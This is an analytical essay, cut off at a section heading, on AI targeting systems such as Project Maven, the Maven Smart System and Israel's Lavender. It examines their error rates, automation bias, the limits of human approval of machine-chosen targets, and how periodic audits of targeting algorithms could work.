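Maven began because the US military had more drone cameras over Iraq and Afghanistan than analysts to watch the footage, and some of it went unwatched. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*, recounts how Drew Cukor, a Marine colonel, proposed using artificial intelligence to go through the footage. His team paid a start-up $120,000 for a demonstration in which a white dot appeared whenever a particular object came into view. The deputy secretary of defense approved the project in April 2017.

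Programs called computer-vision models pick out people and places in images. Developers train a model on thousands of images in which people have marked and named the objects, and it learns to draw a box around similar objects in new images and label them. Its labels can only be as specific as the categories it learned. Manson told Democracy Now!'s *The AI War on Iran* that a target could be as small as three pixels and that Microsoft, one of the early suppliers, reduced its categories to just people and vehicles. Experienced staff could tell a weapon on someone's shoulder from a basket of groceries, but the early models could not. A model that labels everyone "person" does not distinguish fighters from civilians or adults from children.

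The military first used Maven in the field in Somalia in late 2017. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* repeated a claim that, after a week, the software identified people, vehicles and types of building with about 80 percent accuracy. But according to Manson's later account, based on hundreds of interviews, the special operations troops found it useless and disconnected it. They began using it after a contractor helped them, and during one raid it detected a person hiding in bushes whom the human screeners had missed. Even then, more than half of its detections were wrong.

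### From detection to strike options

Maven now does much more than label video. Its main product, the Maven Smart System, is a platform by the software company Palantir that combines intelligence and weapons planning on one map. OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024) describes a 2020 exercise in North Carolina in which an early version scanned satellite images and suggested a decommissioned tank as a target. Soldiers confirmed that it was a tank, and the system sent a message to a rocket launcher.

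CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* gives the fullest public account of the current version. The process has four steps:

1. **Combining sources.** The system puts drone video, satellite images, radar, intercepted signals and documents on one map. The version that US Central Command used in the Middle East in 2024 drew on 179 sources. Cukor said that before such software, analysts spent 97 percent of their time collecting data and 3 percent analysing it.
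2. **Detecting objects.** Computer-vision models find possible targets and put a yellow box around each one. Analysts are supposed to check the labels.
3. **Matching a target with a weapon.** A user selects a target, and the software proposes and ranks the aircraft or launchers that could hit it. The user can compare them by distance, fuel and time to strike.
4. **Ordering and watching the strike.** The user sends the order through the same system and sees the result on its video feeds.

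Maven therefore has some part in most of the six stages of a strike, which staff used to handle on separate systems. The Pentagon's AI chief said it had replaced "six, eight, ten" of those systems, according to *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026). With fewer systems, staff copy less data and have fewer chances to mistype a coordinate. But a wrong entry on the map can now reach the crew without anyone retyping it, and retyping was one of the few steps that required a person to look at the entry.

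By 2026 the system also included Anthropic's Claude, a large language model, which is the kind of program behind chatbots. According to CSIS, language models let analysts ask questions in ordinary English, look for patterns across thousands of detections and suggest courses of action. Military Times also reports that Claude ranked targets by strategic importance and drafted legal justifications for strikes. If that is right, the software does part of the work of planners and lawyers as well as analysts. CSIS mentions neither use, so the claim needs better evidence. After a dispute with Anthropic over permitted uses, the Pentagon told its suppliers to remove Claude, and CSIS could not establish which model would replace it.

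In the war with Iran, which began in February 2026, Maven identified top-priority targets and helped choose the weapons, according to senior officials cited in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026). US forces hit more than 1,000 targets on the first day. Manson told GZERO Media (2026) that the system could process about 1,000 targets a day before it had language models and 5,000 with them. But after three weeks the campaign had settled at 300 to 500 targets a day, according to a CSIS estimate cited by Al-Monitor (2026). If both figures are roughly right, the software could process targets about ten times faster than the military was striking them, so its capacity did not limit the pace of strikes.

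### How many people does it replace?

The usual evidence for Maven's efficiency comes from *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a study of how the Army's 18th Airborne Corps developed the system. The study reports that, with Maven, a targeting cell of roughly 20 people matched the performance of the Iraq war cell that dealt with urgent targets, which had over 2,000 staff and a reputation as the most efficient in US military history.

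The comparison shows little about mistakes, because the study gives no error rate for either group. The Corps achieved its result in exercises that ended with live fire at practice targets, where there were no civilians to mistake for fighters. Its commander judged the project by how efficiently it handled targets. Probasco's team watched one exercise and interviewed people who had built or used the system. Army leaders hoped to go further and make 1,000 decisions an hour about which targets to choose or dismiss. If 20 people shared that work equally, each would have 72 seconds per decision.

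Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, made a larger claim. He said that planning about 1,000 targets for the Iraq war took 50 to 100 people six months, and that in the Iran war one person did the equivalent work for twice as many targets in two weeks. Palantir sells the software, and the public has no way to check the figure. His staffing figure for Iraq is also far lower than Probasco's 2,000, probably because he meant targets planned before the war and she meant urgent ones. The size of the gain depends heavily on which job a speaker picks for comparison.

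### How accurate is it?

The best-known accuracy figures for Maven are out of date. In Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024, the system identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, its accuracy fell below 30 percent. Military Times still quoted these figures in 2026, although the models had changed by then. The figures also don't separate missed objects from false positives, and only false positives put the wrong thing on a target list.

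No newer figure is public. The Pentagon and Palantir declined to tell Al-Monitor how Maven had performed in Iran. CSIS claims that the system can speed up decisions without loss of rigour, but gives no error rate. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) found no evidence that Maven had made targeting more accurate.

Maven's use has grown quickly, from about 20,000 users in May 2025 to more than 100,000 by September 2026, according to Harper (2026) in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*. Terrill (2026) reports in *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* that the Marine Corps opened it to every command, including the reserves, in October 2026. Not all of these users choose targets. The Marines, for instance, also use it to file routine situation reports.

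### Errors that enter before any algorithm runs

Many targeting errors begin in the data, where a better algorithm may not help. The simplest error is to assume that whoever carries a phone is its owner, as the analysts who followed a target's mother did. SKYNET has the same weakness at an earlier stage. If two brothers share a phone, the program treats them as one person who travels a great deal, and may score that person as a courier. The source of the data can also be a problem. Foreign governments with their own agendas often supplied the intercepts that the United States used, according to a leaked 2013 military document.

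Location records go out of date. An analyst may correctly record the coordinates of a barracks, but ten years later the building may be a clinic. A system that combines many sources will put the old entry on the same map as new video, and the display may not show the change unless someone looks at the site again. Outdated intelligence of this kind reportedly led to the 2026 strike on a school in Minab, Iran.

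Models are less accurate when the place where the military uses them does not resemble their training images. *Point, click, destroy*, a press review of Manson's book, reports that models with a 70 percent success rate in Afghanistan had only a 30 percent rate in the Philippines, where people stood in front of green jungle instead of dusty ground. In Ukraine, the models had trouble with snow and with tanks that had lost their turrets. Developers can fix some of these problems if users notice them. Soldiers in Probasco's study saw performance drop when the weather changed and worked with the developers to improve the model. But a model's confidence score may not reveal the problem. In 2021 an Air Force general blamed training data for the failures of an experimental targeting program that was right about 25 percent of the time but reported 90 percent confidence.

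The labels in SKYNET's training data are a subtler problem, because they came from earlier suspicion. To add to the seven phones it already had as examples, the NSA searched its intelligence reports for the word "courier" and collected the mobile numbers in them. It then kept the numbers with "interesting" travel patterns. A number can appear in such a report because its owner is a courier or because he sold a courier a car. Keeping only the frequent travellers also built in the assumption that couriers travel a lot, which the program was supposed to test. The new examples cut the false-alarm rate by more than 95 percent, but the known couriers ranked slightly lower than before on the NSA's own measure.

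The NSA then judged the program partly by how many high-scoring phones the agency was already monitoring. A program trained on the agency's suspicions and then tested against them can repeat an old mistake and make it look like a new finding. Zaidan's case shows how this might happen. An official had already put him in the terrorism database, and his high score could then seem to confirm the entry, even though neither was evidence that he had carried a message for anyone.

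Language models can also introduce errors, because they can write the intelligence that other people and programs then rely on. In the spring of 2026, an analyst at US Special Operations Command gave a chatbot information about a Chinese ship's cargo, and it wrongly identified the cargo as material for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst used AI again to format the finding as a standard intelligence report and sent it out, according to CNN reporting summarised in Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship*. Armed personnel were preparing to board the ship and aircraft were already in the air by the time officials looked closely at the report and found the mistake.

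## Does human approval catch the machine's mistakes?

Human approval catches a program's mistakes only when approvers have enough time and information to disagree with it. Some Israeli officers say that approvers in Gaza often had neither when they used Lavender, the army's system for marking suspected militants. By these officers' account, approvers spent seconds on a name without looking at the evidence behind it. The army denies this. An experiment on American officer cadets had more encouraging results, but the cadets could see the evidence for themselves.

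### How officers say the army used Lavender

Two sister news sites, +972 Magazine and Local Call, revealed the Lavender targeting system in April 2024. +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024) relies on accounts from six Israeli intelligence officers who served in the Gaza war and worked directly with AI targeting. They said Lavender used mass surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents and gave almost every one of them a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant.

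Lavender's method resembles SKYNET's, with known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad as the training examples. A book by the commander of Unit 8200, the army's signals intelligence unit, describes such a system without naming Lavender. It lists things that could raise a person's score, such as being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant, getting a new phone every few months, or moving house often. Anyone who scored above a threshold became a potential target.

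Before the war, the Israeli army reserved the term "human target" for senior commanders, whom it was prepared to kill at home even if civilians were with them. An officer had to cross-check the evidence of each commander's rank, find his address and work out when he was home. After the Hamas-led attack of 7 October 2023, which killed around 1,200 people in Israel, the army extended the category to every member of Hamas's military wing, tens of thousands of people and far too many for officers to research individually.

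At first, officers used Lavender only as an aid. About two weeks into the war, according to the sources, intelligence staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred people the program had selected and found that it had been right about their Hamas affiliation 90 percent of the time. The army then gave officers sweeping approval to adopt Lavender's lists. They no longer had to find out why the program had picked someone or examine the raw intelligence. Four of the sources said Lavender marked up to 37,000 people.

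A senior officer whom the magazine calls B. said that the remaining human check took him about 20 seconds per target. He mainly made sure that the person was male, because the military wings of the two groups have no women in their ranks. He did dozens of these checks a day and said he had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". Once he had confirmed the target's sex, the only question left was how many civilians the strike would endanger.

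### What a 20-second check can catch

Checking 37,000 names at 20 seconds each takes about 206 hours, or roughly five weeks' work for one person. If 10 percent of the names were wrong, about 3,700 people on the list did not belong there.

The real number could be quite different. A sample of several hundred leaves some uncertainty even if staff drew it perfectly. With 300 names, for example, the true error rate could plausibly be from about 7 to 13 percent, or roughly 2,500 to 5,000 people.

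A bigger problem is that the 90 percent figure holds only for the threshold that staff tested. B. said the army attacked people with lower scores on days when it ran out of targets. He also said that the list peaked at 37,000 and that its length changed with the definition of a Hamas operative. As with SKYNET, a lower threshold reduces precision, so the error rate on the longest list was probably above 10 percent.

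Affiliation with Hamas is also a loose standard, because Hamas governed Gaza and employed police officers and civil defence workers. A source who worked with the team that trained Lavender said the training data included employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry, whom he did not consider militants. If the staff who checked the sample counted such people as correct identifications, some of the 90 percent were civilians. A sound audit would settle the definition before testing and repeat the test whenever the threshold changed.

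Checking that the target is male would remove few of these errors. If one in ten of the 3,700 were a woman, an officer who caught every one would remove 370 names and leave 3,330 innocent men on the list. According to B., most of Lavender's mistakes arose when a militant had given his phone to his son, his older brother or "just a random man". An officer who checks only for a male voice would notice if a militant had given his phone to his wife, but not if he had given it to his brother. The same check would also miss errors involving a male police officer whose calls resemble a militant's, or a man who shares a militant's name and nickname.

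### The army's denial and later reporting

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) rejects most of this account. *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (The Guardian, 2024) calls some of the claims baseless and describes Lavender as "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence on members of armed groups. The IDF said that the database is not a list of people it may attack, and that it does not use any artificial intelligence that identifies terrorists or tries to predict whether a person is one. It also said that its directives require analysts to examine each target independently and verify that it meets the legal definition.

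The claim about prediction is hard to reconcile with other evidence. In a 2023 lecture at Tel Aviv University, the head of Unit 8200's data science and AI centre described a system that finds "dangerous people" by their similarity to known militants. He said his staff ranked the results and set a threshold, and stressed that people make the final decisions. The Washington Post reported in December 2024 that three people familiar with Lavender said it scored how likely each person was to be a militant.

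*Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians* (Kingsley, 2024), a New York Times investigation, fits the army's description better. It describes Lavender as one of several databases that list the phone numbers and home addresses of suspected militants. Both descriptions could be true, because a database can store a score next to each name. What officers did after they found a name there matters more than how Lavender is described.

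The later reports suggest that practice varied widely. According to The Washington Post, vetting a target from Lavender or from the Gospel, which suggests buildings and other places to strike, took from three minutes to five hours. Before the war, analysts needed two pieces of intelligence from human sources to confirm a Lavender prediction, but the army cut that to one when the war began. One soldier said that poorly trained troops in the Gaza division had sometimes attacked people without confirming the prediction. Another person said that at certain times the only requirement was that the target was male.

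At least eight officers told Kingsley's team that the amount of checking differed from unit to unit. Some would confirm a man as a militant only if they overheard him talking about his part in Hamas's military wing. Three officers said that in other units a listing by Lavender was enough. The army replied that this was never its policy and that superiors would have overruled any analyst who relied on Lavender alone.

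In a footnote to *What is Human in Judgment*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) conclude that early reports of decisions made in seconds were probably wrong, citing The Washington Post's investigation. That investigation contradicts the idea that 20 seconds was the norm everywhere, but it supports the claim that some soldiers checked only the target's sex or nothing at all. Elliott points out in *Expedient or Reckless* that the army never explicitly denied the 20-second figure in its statement. He thinks the army was describing how the process should work, while the officers were describing what happened under pressure, which is probably the best way to reconcile the two accounts.

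The evidence has serious gaps. The figure of 20 seconds comes from B. alone, the figure of 37,000 comes from four unnamed officers, and nobody has published the results of the sample check. Cox, a former military lawyer, replied to Elliott that unnamed sources may be biased or lack personal knowledge, and that scholars should treat reports based on them with extreme caution. The officers had a reason to stay anonymous, since describing military technology without permission is a crime in Israel. But because they are anonymous, outsiders can't tell whether the three news organisations spoke to some of the same people. Human Rights Watch (2024) had to study the army's digital tools from public statements, press reports, interviews and material the army had apparently put online by mistake.

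The sources also disagree about timing. One officer said the mass bombing of junior militants lasted only a week or two, but the sweeping approval reportedly came about two weeks into the war. Another said the list grew to tens of thousands a few weeks after the war began. If the first officer is right, the army may have attacked far fewer of the 37,000 than the size of the list suggests. Neither the 37,000 nor the 3,700 errors is a count of people killed.

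### Why the checks became weaker

Officers were under intense pressure to find targets. According to Kingsley, the air force used up much of its list of vetted targets within days, and five officers said their superiors encouraged them to propose a certain number each day. B. recalled commanders shouting for more targets. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, an analysis for a British defence think tank, concludes that the army used these tools more for speed than for accuracy.

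A shortage of staff does not fully explain the 20-second checks. The Washington Post reported that about 300 soldiers worked around the clock in the army's target centre early in the war. Spending half an hour on each of the 37,000 names would have taken 18,500 hours, or about 62 hours per soldier, which is roughly five 12-hour shifts. The soldiers also had other work, including targets from the Gospel, so the checks would have taken longer in practice, but probably weeks rather than years. By B.'s own figures, even 90 checks a day would have taken him only half an hour.

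The army seems to have shortened the check because it did not think every target deserved the time. One officer defended this by saying that a senior commander was worth an analyst's time but a junior militant was not, and he accepted that the army would sometimes attack the wrong person as a result. His reasoning rests on the value of the target, but the people harmed by such mistakes are not targets. The same order that widened the range of targets also let officers risk up to 20 civilian lives in each strike, so a strike on one wrongly identified person could kill a whole household.

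B. said he trusted a statistical system more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier, and that everyone there had lost people. Angry and exhausted people do make bad decisions, but the program did not remove them from the process. They still chose its threshold and lowered it when they wanted more targets. The old rule requiring two human sources would have restrained both a grieving soldier and the program.

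+972 Magazine's sources said that the army had essentially asked them to treat Lavender's output as an order, so automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output with less checking than it needs, may not explain all of this. Kahn and colleagues argue that if a military's procedures require staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, the fault lies with the senior officers who wrote the procedures. Better training for approvers would not fix that, because they would still be under instructions not to use their own judgement.

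### How cadets and civilians handled wrong advice

Kahn and colleagues describe their study as the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population. In May 2025 they tested 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. For comparison, they used a survey Horowitz and Kahn published in 2024, which covered 9,000 adults in the United States, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden, the United Kingdom, China and Russia. To match the cadets, they included only the 702 respondents who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

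Each participant had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or an enemy, based on the taper of the wing, the shape of its tip and the shape of the tail. After five practice rounds, they judged ten aircraft. They had 10 or 7 seconds for each, and some of the features were partly or fully hidden. They gave an answer, received advice in most rounds, and could then change it.

The researchers randomly varied whether the advice came from an algorithm or a human analyst, and whether it was right or wrong. Participants also learned either that the adviser had "undergone extensive testing and training" or that testing was still under way. In a few rounds they received no advice.

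The main results come from the five easier rounds, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to work out the answer. Cadets changed a right answer to a wrong one on the algorithm's advice in 3.9 percent of trials, compared with 9 percent for the public. Those percentages understate the problem because they include the roughly half of trials in which the algorithm was right. Looking only at trials with wrong advice and adjusting for differences between the groups, the researchers estimated that 8.3 percent of cadets' answers and 18.2 percent of the public's followed that advice.

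At the cadets' rate, approvers would have let through about 300 of 3,700 wrong names. This is a fairly good result, but it assumes that they look at the evidence and form a view. An officer who checks only the target's sex has no basis for rejecting the program's choice of target on any other ground.

The study also found that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 percent of trials, and it concluded that people distrusted algorithms more often than they over-relied on them. That conclusion looks shaky because the calculation seems to include rounds in which the algorithm agreed with a cadet's correct answer, so the cadet had nothing to change. The 516 cadet trials it uses are almost exactly the number of easier rounds in which an algorithm gave advice. Counting those agreements as rejections would greatly exaggerate the distrust.

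The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when they had heard that the adviser was thoroughly tested, and it made little difference whether the adviser was a human or an algorithm. Kahn and colleagues see this as well-judged trust, but the description had no connection to whether the advice was right, because the researchers had assigned both at random. Outside the experiment, such a description is only as reliable as the testing behind it, and an officer who hears that Lavender is 90 percent accurate may become less careful for the same reason.

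It is not clear why the cadets followed wrong advice less often than the public. They were much better at the task, with 77 percent correct in practice against the public's 52 percent, which is barely better than guessing between two answers. The gap in following wrong advice remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, age, sex, trust in AI and knowledge of it. West Point's training may explain the difference, as Kahn and colleagues suggest, but lessons about AI may not be the part that matters, because people who knew more about AI were no less likely to follow wrong advice in that analysis. The difference could also come from how West Point selects its students, or from the cadets taking the survey three years after the public did.

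The earlier survey found a more complicated relationship with knowledge. Horowitz and Kahn compared it to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their understanding of it. Only 25 of the survey's 9,000 respondents answered both quiz questions about AI correctly, compared with 33 of the 236 cadets.

The experiment had time limits but no real stakes. Cadets received a tiny amount of course credit, nobody could die, and the survey took about 12 minutes, whereas an approver in a war may see hundreds of names a week for months. The study also measured only mistakes in which people follow a wrong suggestion. It could not measure mistakes in which people miss something because the machine did not point it out.

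Another difference from Gaza, which probably matters more, is that the advice in the experiment was wrong half the time, so people had good reason to doubt it. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues cite, found that people make more errors of this kind when a system is consistently very accurate than when its accuracy varies. B. described the same process, saying that officers checked Lavender's results at first but stopped when they saw that it was usually right. A program that is right nine times in ten may therefore get less scrutiny than a less accurate one, and the wrong names will be harder to notice among the correct ones.

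People can also overrule a machine when it is right. In 1988 the warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, and the crew overruled it under extreme stress. So a rule that encourages approvers to overrule software more often could cause deaths as well as prevent them.

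### When a signature makes a bad system look safe

Ben Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, argues that requiring human oversight can legitimise flawed systems. People often cannot do the checking expected of them, but the requirement still reassures the public and lets the institution keep using a program without having to show that it works.

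In the Gaza dispute, the army responded to questions about Lavender's errors by saying that an analyst must verify every target, but it gave no figure for how many wrong names the analysts caught. Both sides agree that a person approved the program's targets before they were bombed. They disagree about whether that person's review did anything useful, which a signature alone can't show.

*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) lists four conditions for effective oversight, taken from earlier work by Sterz and colleagues. Overseers need the power to intervene, enough knowledge to recognise a problem, control over their own state of mind, and the motivation to do the job properly. By B.'s account, officers in his position met few of these conditions. They could reject a target who was a woman, but they did not have to know why Lavender had picked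 each target. Many were grieving, and their superiors wanted more targets.

Human approval can be useful even if Green is right. The officers who waited until they had heard a man discuss his role in Hamas were doing a real check, which could have exposed many of Lavender's mistakes. But Green argues that those officers and B. equally satisfy the rule "an officer must approve".

### Why more signatures may add little

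Adding approvers can strengthen a weak approval process, but it helps less when they make the same mistakes. Suppose each approver misses half of the wrong names. If three of them judge independently and any one can block a strike, a wrong name gets through only when all three miss it. The chance of that is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 12.5 percent. If all three rely on the same file and it misleads them in the same way, they will miss the same names, and up to 50 percent of the wrong names will get through.

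Most real cases fall somewhere between these two. Suppose that 40 percent of the wrong names come with a file that would mislead any reader, for instance by linking a phone to the wrong brother. The files for the other 60 percent have a visible flaw, which each approver overlooks one time in six. A single approver would miss half of the wrong names (40 percent plus one-sixth of 60 percent). Three approvers would catch nearly all of the visible flaws but would still approve the names with misleading files.

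| Arrangement | Wrong names that get through | Out of 3,700 |
|---|---|---|
| One approver | 50% | 1,850 |
| Three approvers who judge independently | 12.5% | about 460 |
| Three approvers, with 40% of errors hidden by the file | about 40% | about 1,490 |
| Three approvers who all make the same mistakes | 50% | 1,850 |

These figures also assume that people work as hard when others will check the same name, which may not be true. If each of three independent approvers relaxes and misses 80 percent of the errors instead of 50, about 51 percent get through, slightly more than with one careful approver. Extra approvers also block more real militants from being targeted. If each wrongly rejects one in ten, three independent approvers together reject about 27 percent.

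A separate review of the evidence, such as the National Counterterrorism Center's assessment of American nominations, usually helps more than another signature. The army's old rule for Lavender went further by requiring two pieces of human intelligence for each prediction. If each piece independently exposed half of the wrong names, requiring two would leave 925 of the 3,700 wrong names on the list, while requiring one would leave 1,850.

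Senior officers can't judge how independent their evidence is if nobody tells them where it came from. A former senior official told The Washington Post that reports to Israeli commanders did not distinguish findings by algorithms from findings by people. He was not sure that the staff who prepared the reports knew the difference. A commander could therefore read two reports based on the same score and believe that an analyst had confirmed the program's finding.

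An approver with different expertise can also catch different errors. Cox, the former military lawyer, wrote that he took part in thousands of legal reviews of targets and often noticed problems that others would have missed, which prevented civilian deaths on several occasions. Nobody can verify his account, but it is plausible because a lawyer asks different questions from an intelligence analyst.

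Lawyers also need time to review targets. Israel said it struck 3,600 targets in the first 100 hours of its campaign, or 36 an hour. Elliott guessed that about ten lawyers were on duty at once, which would have given them roughly 17 minutes per target if one lawyer reviewed each. He thought careful review at that pace was implausible. Cox replied that a lawyer need not see every file, particularly in a large war. If he is right, lawyers do not check most targets in the large wars where software produces the most names.

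### Ways to make approvers catch more

The best-supported general advice is to make people verify the machine's answer for themselves. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which found that designs encouraging critical engagement and independent verification did most to reduce automation bias. Having the machine explain its answer is a less reliable remedy, because explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI.

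Every participant in the West Point experiment made their own judgment before seeing the algorithm's answer, and most of them kept it when the algorithm gave wrong advice. We can't tell from the experiment how much this order helped, because no group saw the advice first. To use the same order for a kill list, the approver would need to study a person's calls and movements without knowing the score. The files would also have to include people whom the program had not marked, or the approver would know that every person had already scored highly.

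A supervisor can test approvers by adding files on known civilians to their workload and counting how many they approve. If they approve 60 out of 100, the check is failing, even if every strike has the required signatures. Lavender's sample check reportedly measured how often the program was wrong. Planting files would also have shown how often officers noticed its errors, which matters just as much. The planted files should include men, because an officer who checks only the target's sex would reject every woman and look far more careful than he was. A planted file could lead to a real strike, so someone must remove every one before it can reach a crew.

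A system can enforce a minimum review time by blocking approval until that time has passed. This would prevent 20-second decisions, but it can't make reviewers think about the case. Faas and colleagues gave experts in computer science and psychology 20 minutes to check an AI's marking of 82 exam answers, which is less than 15 seconds for each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to learn where the AI was weak and concentrate on borderline cases, but the study did not measure whether they caught more errors that way. With a list like Lavender's, reviewers using this approach would spend most of their time on people just above the threshold, although someone wrongly linked to a phone can also have a very high score.

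Rules can require approvers to write down why a person is a lawful target, using evidence other than the program's score. "He is male" would not be enough, while "he discussed his unit's orders on a call this morning" would give the next approver something to check. But busy people copy and paste, so the reasons are useful only if someone compares a sample with the recordings and has the authority to stop the strikes when the two do not match.

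## What would a periodic review of a targeting algorithm involve?

In a periodic review, analysts check a random sample of the people a targeting program has marked, estimate how many were marked wrongly, and report the result to someone who can switch the program off. They repeat this for as long as the military uses the program. No public American rule requires such a review of decision-support software. Existing rules mainly cover weapons, and mostly apply before a weapon enters service.

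### What the existing rules require

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires a state to determine whether international law would prohibit the use of a new weapon, means or method of warfare in some or all circumstances. The duty applies when the state studies, develops, acquires or adopts it. "Means or method" is broad enough to cover software like Lavender, but the duty arises when the software is new, and it concerns legality. A lawyer could correctly conclude that an army may use a program to rank suspects, and the program could still be wrong about one name in five a year later. Neither the United States nor Israel has joined the treaty, although the United States reviews its weapons under its own policy.

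The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the latest public version of Directive 3000.09, makes that legal review part of a longer process. Three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before fielding, with exceptions for some defensive and non-lethal systems. Before fielding, they must verify that the military has tested the weapon under realistic conditions and has a way to detect changes in its environment, data or use. A modified weapon needs a new approval if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ substantially from those already approved. The deputy secretary of defense can waive these approvals when there is an urgent military need.

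The directive probably does not cover a program that only scores phone records, but it may cover Maven. The directive's definition of a semi-autonomous weapon includes weapon systems that identify possible targets, cue them to operators and rank them. Maven does all three and can also send an order to a launcher. If the Pentagon's lawyers agreed that Maven fits the definition, it would need testing, a legal review at purchase and after modification, and monitoring for changes that call for more tests. It would not need the senior officials' approval, and the directive would still not set a date for the next test.

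The directive also aims to prevent a different kind of mistake, "unintended engagements", meaning the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend to target. A missile veering into the wrong house would be one example. But if a program wrongly labels a man a militant, an officer approves the strike and the missile kills him, the military has, on a literal reading, hit its intended target. A weapon could therefore pass every test for unintended engagements even if the target list was full of errors.

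The Pentagon's wider AI policies cover decision-support software. Its 2020 ethical principles call for testing AI systems across their "entire life cycles", and a 2021 memo on responsible AI encourages real-time monitoring. Neither sets a review interval, a sample size or a maximum error rate. Alissa Czyz of the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, said the 2021 document was "a memo", not a department instruction.

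Czyz directed a GAO review of how the Pentagon follows these principles. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), GAO surveyed officials from ten AI projects, including tools that identify targets. Officials from three projects did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project after deployment, and officials from four said their project's requirements were not aligned with the principles. Some of the projects were at an early stage, and ten is a small share of the 378 uses of AI the department had reported by February 2026, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*. Still, a team that does not know whether anyone will monitor its project has probably not planned a periodic review.

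President Trump's order of June 2026 could change some of this. *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon until 3 September to update Directive 3000.09, but it does not appear to have published a new version. The memorandum also calls for a policy on governing AI in national security systems and for standard methods of testing it. Those methods could form the basis of a periodic review, but only if another rule requires someone to use them. Trump also revoked President Biden's 2024 memorandum on the subject and its accompanying guidance, which had called for regular monitoring and periodic human review of high-impact uses.

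Other recent changes favour speed. A week after the order, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth about the risk that a quick revision would shorten testing. In September, Hegseth signed a memo on systems that shoot down or disable drones. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, the memo bars the services from repeating a safety review of the same system and use unless a material change creates a new risk. That rule is sensible for an unchanged launcher but would be a bad one for a program that scores people, which can become less accurate even if its code stays the same.

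The Pentagon's targeting doctrine, as revised in April 2026, also foresees "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", according to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report based on a copy of the document. The doctrine says this requires unambiguous ethical guidelines but does not supply them. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously.

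The law holds commanders responsible for their decisions but places no explicit limits on where they can use AI in targeting, according to Lyngaas in *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*. Gary Corn, a former military lawyer, told Lyngaas that investigators of a mistaken strike would ask whether it was reasonable to rely on the intelligence and on any AI system behind it. A commander who had never seen a measured error rate for the system would have little basis for answering them.

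### Fix the version, the definition and the permitted use

Reviewers first need a record of the program's version, its training data, the threshold score, the area and dates it covers, and the definition of a target. During the review, developers must either leave the program unchanged or log every change. Pentagon rules that took effect in September 2026 already require teams that write software with the help of AI to keep a record of the models, versions and significant datasets they used, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. Those rules are about writing code, so the records would not show which threshold an officer used on a given day.

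The error rate a review finds can depend as much on the definition of a target as on the software. Suppose analysts check 400 names and count 40 as errors, but 30 of the rest are civilian police officers who work for an armed group's government. If the police are not lawful targets, there are 70 errors and the error rate is 17.5 percent instead of 10. Lawyers should decide who counts as a lawful target before anyone sees the results, so that nobody can choose the definition that gives the lower error rate.

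The record should also list the permitted uses of a score. Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Saying "AI"*, observe that people can rarely tell from a system alone whether its use is permissible, which usually depends more on the context and the limits placed on it. Approval to use scores to choose which phones to examine next should therefore expire as soon as anyone uses the scores to put names on a kill list.

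### Draw the sample and check it blind

The reviewers then draw a random sample from everyone the program marked during the period. The sample has to include people marked on the days when commanders were short of targets and officers lowered the threshold. If the unit that runs the program chooses the files, it may pick the complete ones, which are likely to have fewer errors.

Two analysts judge each person in the sample without seeing the program's score or each other's answers. They work from the raw intercepts, images and human reports, because a summary may repeat the program's conclusion. Each analyst answers "target", "not a target" or "cannot tell", and a third analyst looks at the disagreements. The sample should also include some people the program did not mark.

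The analysts should not work for the unit that built the program or the commander who uses it. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* describes a Senate proposal that could make this harder. It would create a new command for robotic and autonomous systems with its own operational test authority. Its testers would know the systems well, but they would work for the command whose systems they were testing.

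A review on this scale is feasible. If two analysts each spend four hours on every file, a sample of 400 files takes 3,200 hours, or four weeks' work for 20 people. The 300 soldiers who reportedly worked in Israel's target centre early in the Gaza war would have worked a total of 3,600 hours in a single day of 12-hour shifts.

### What a sample can prove

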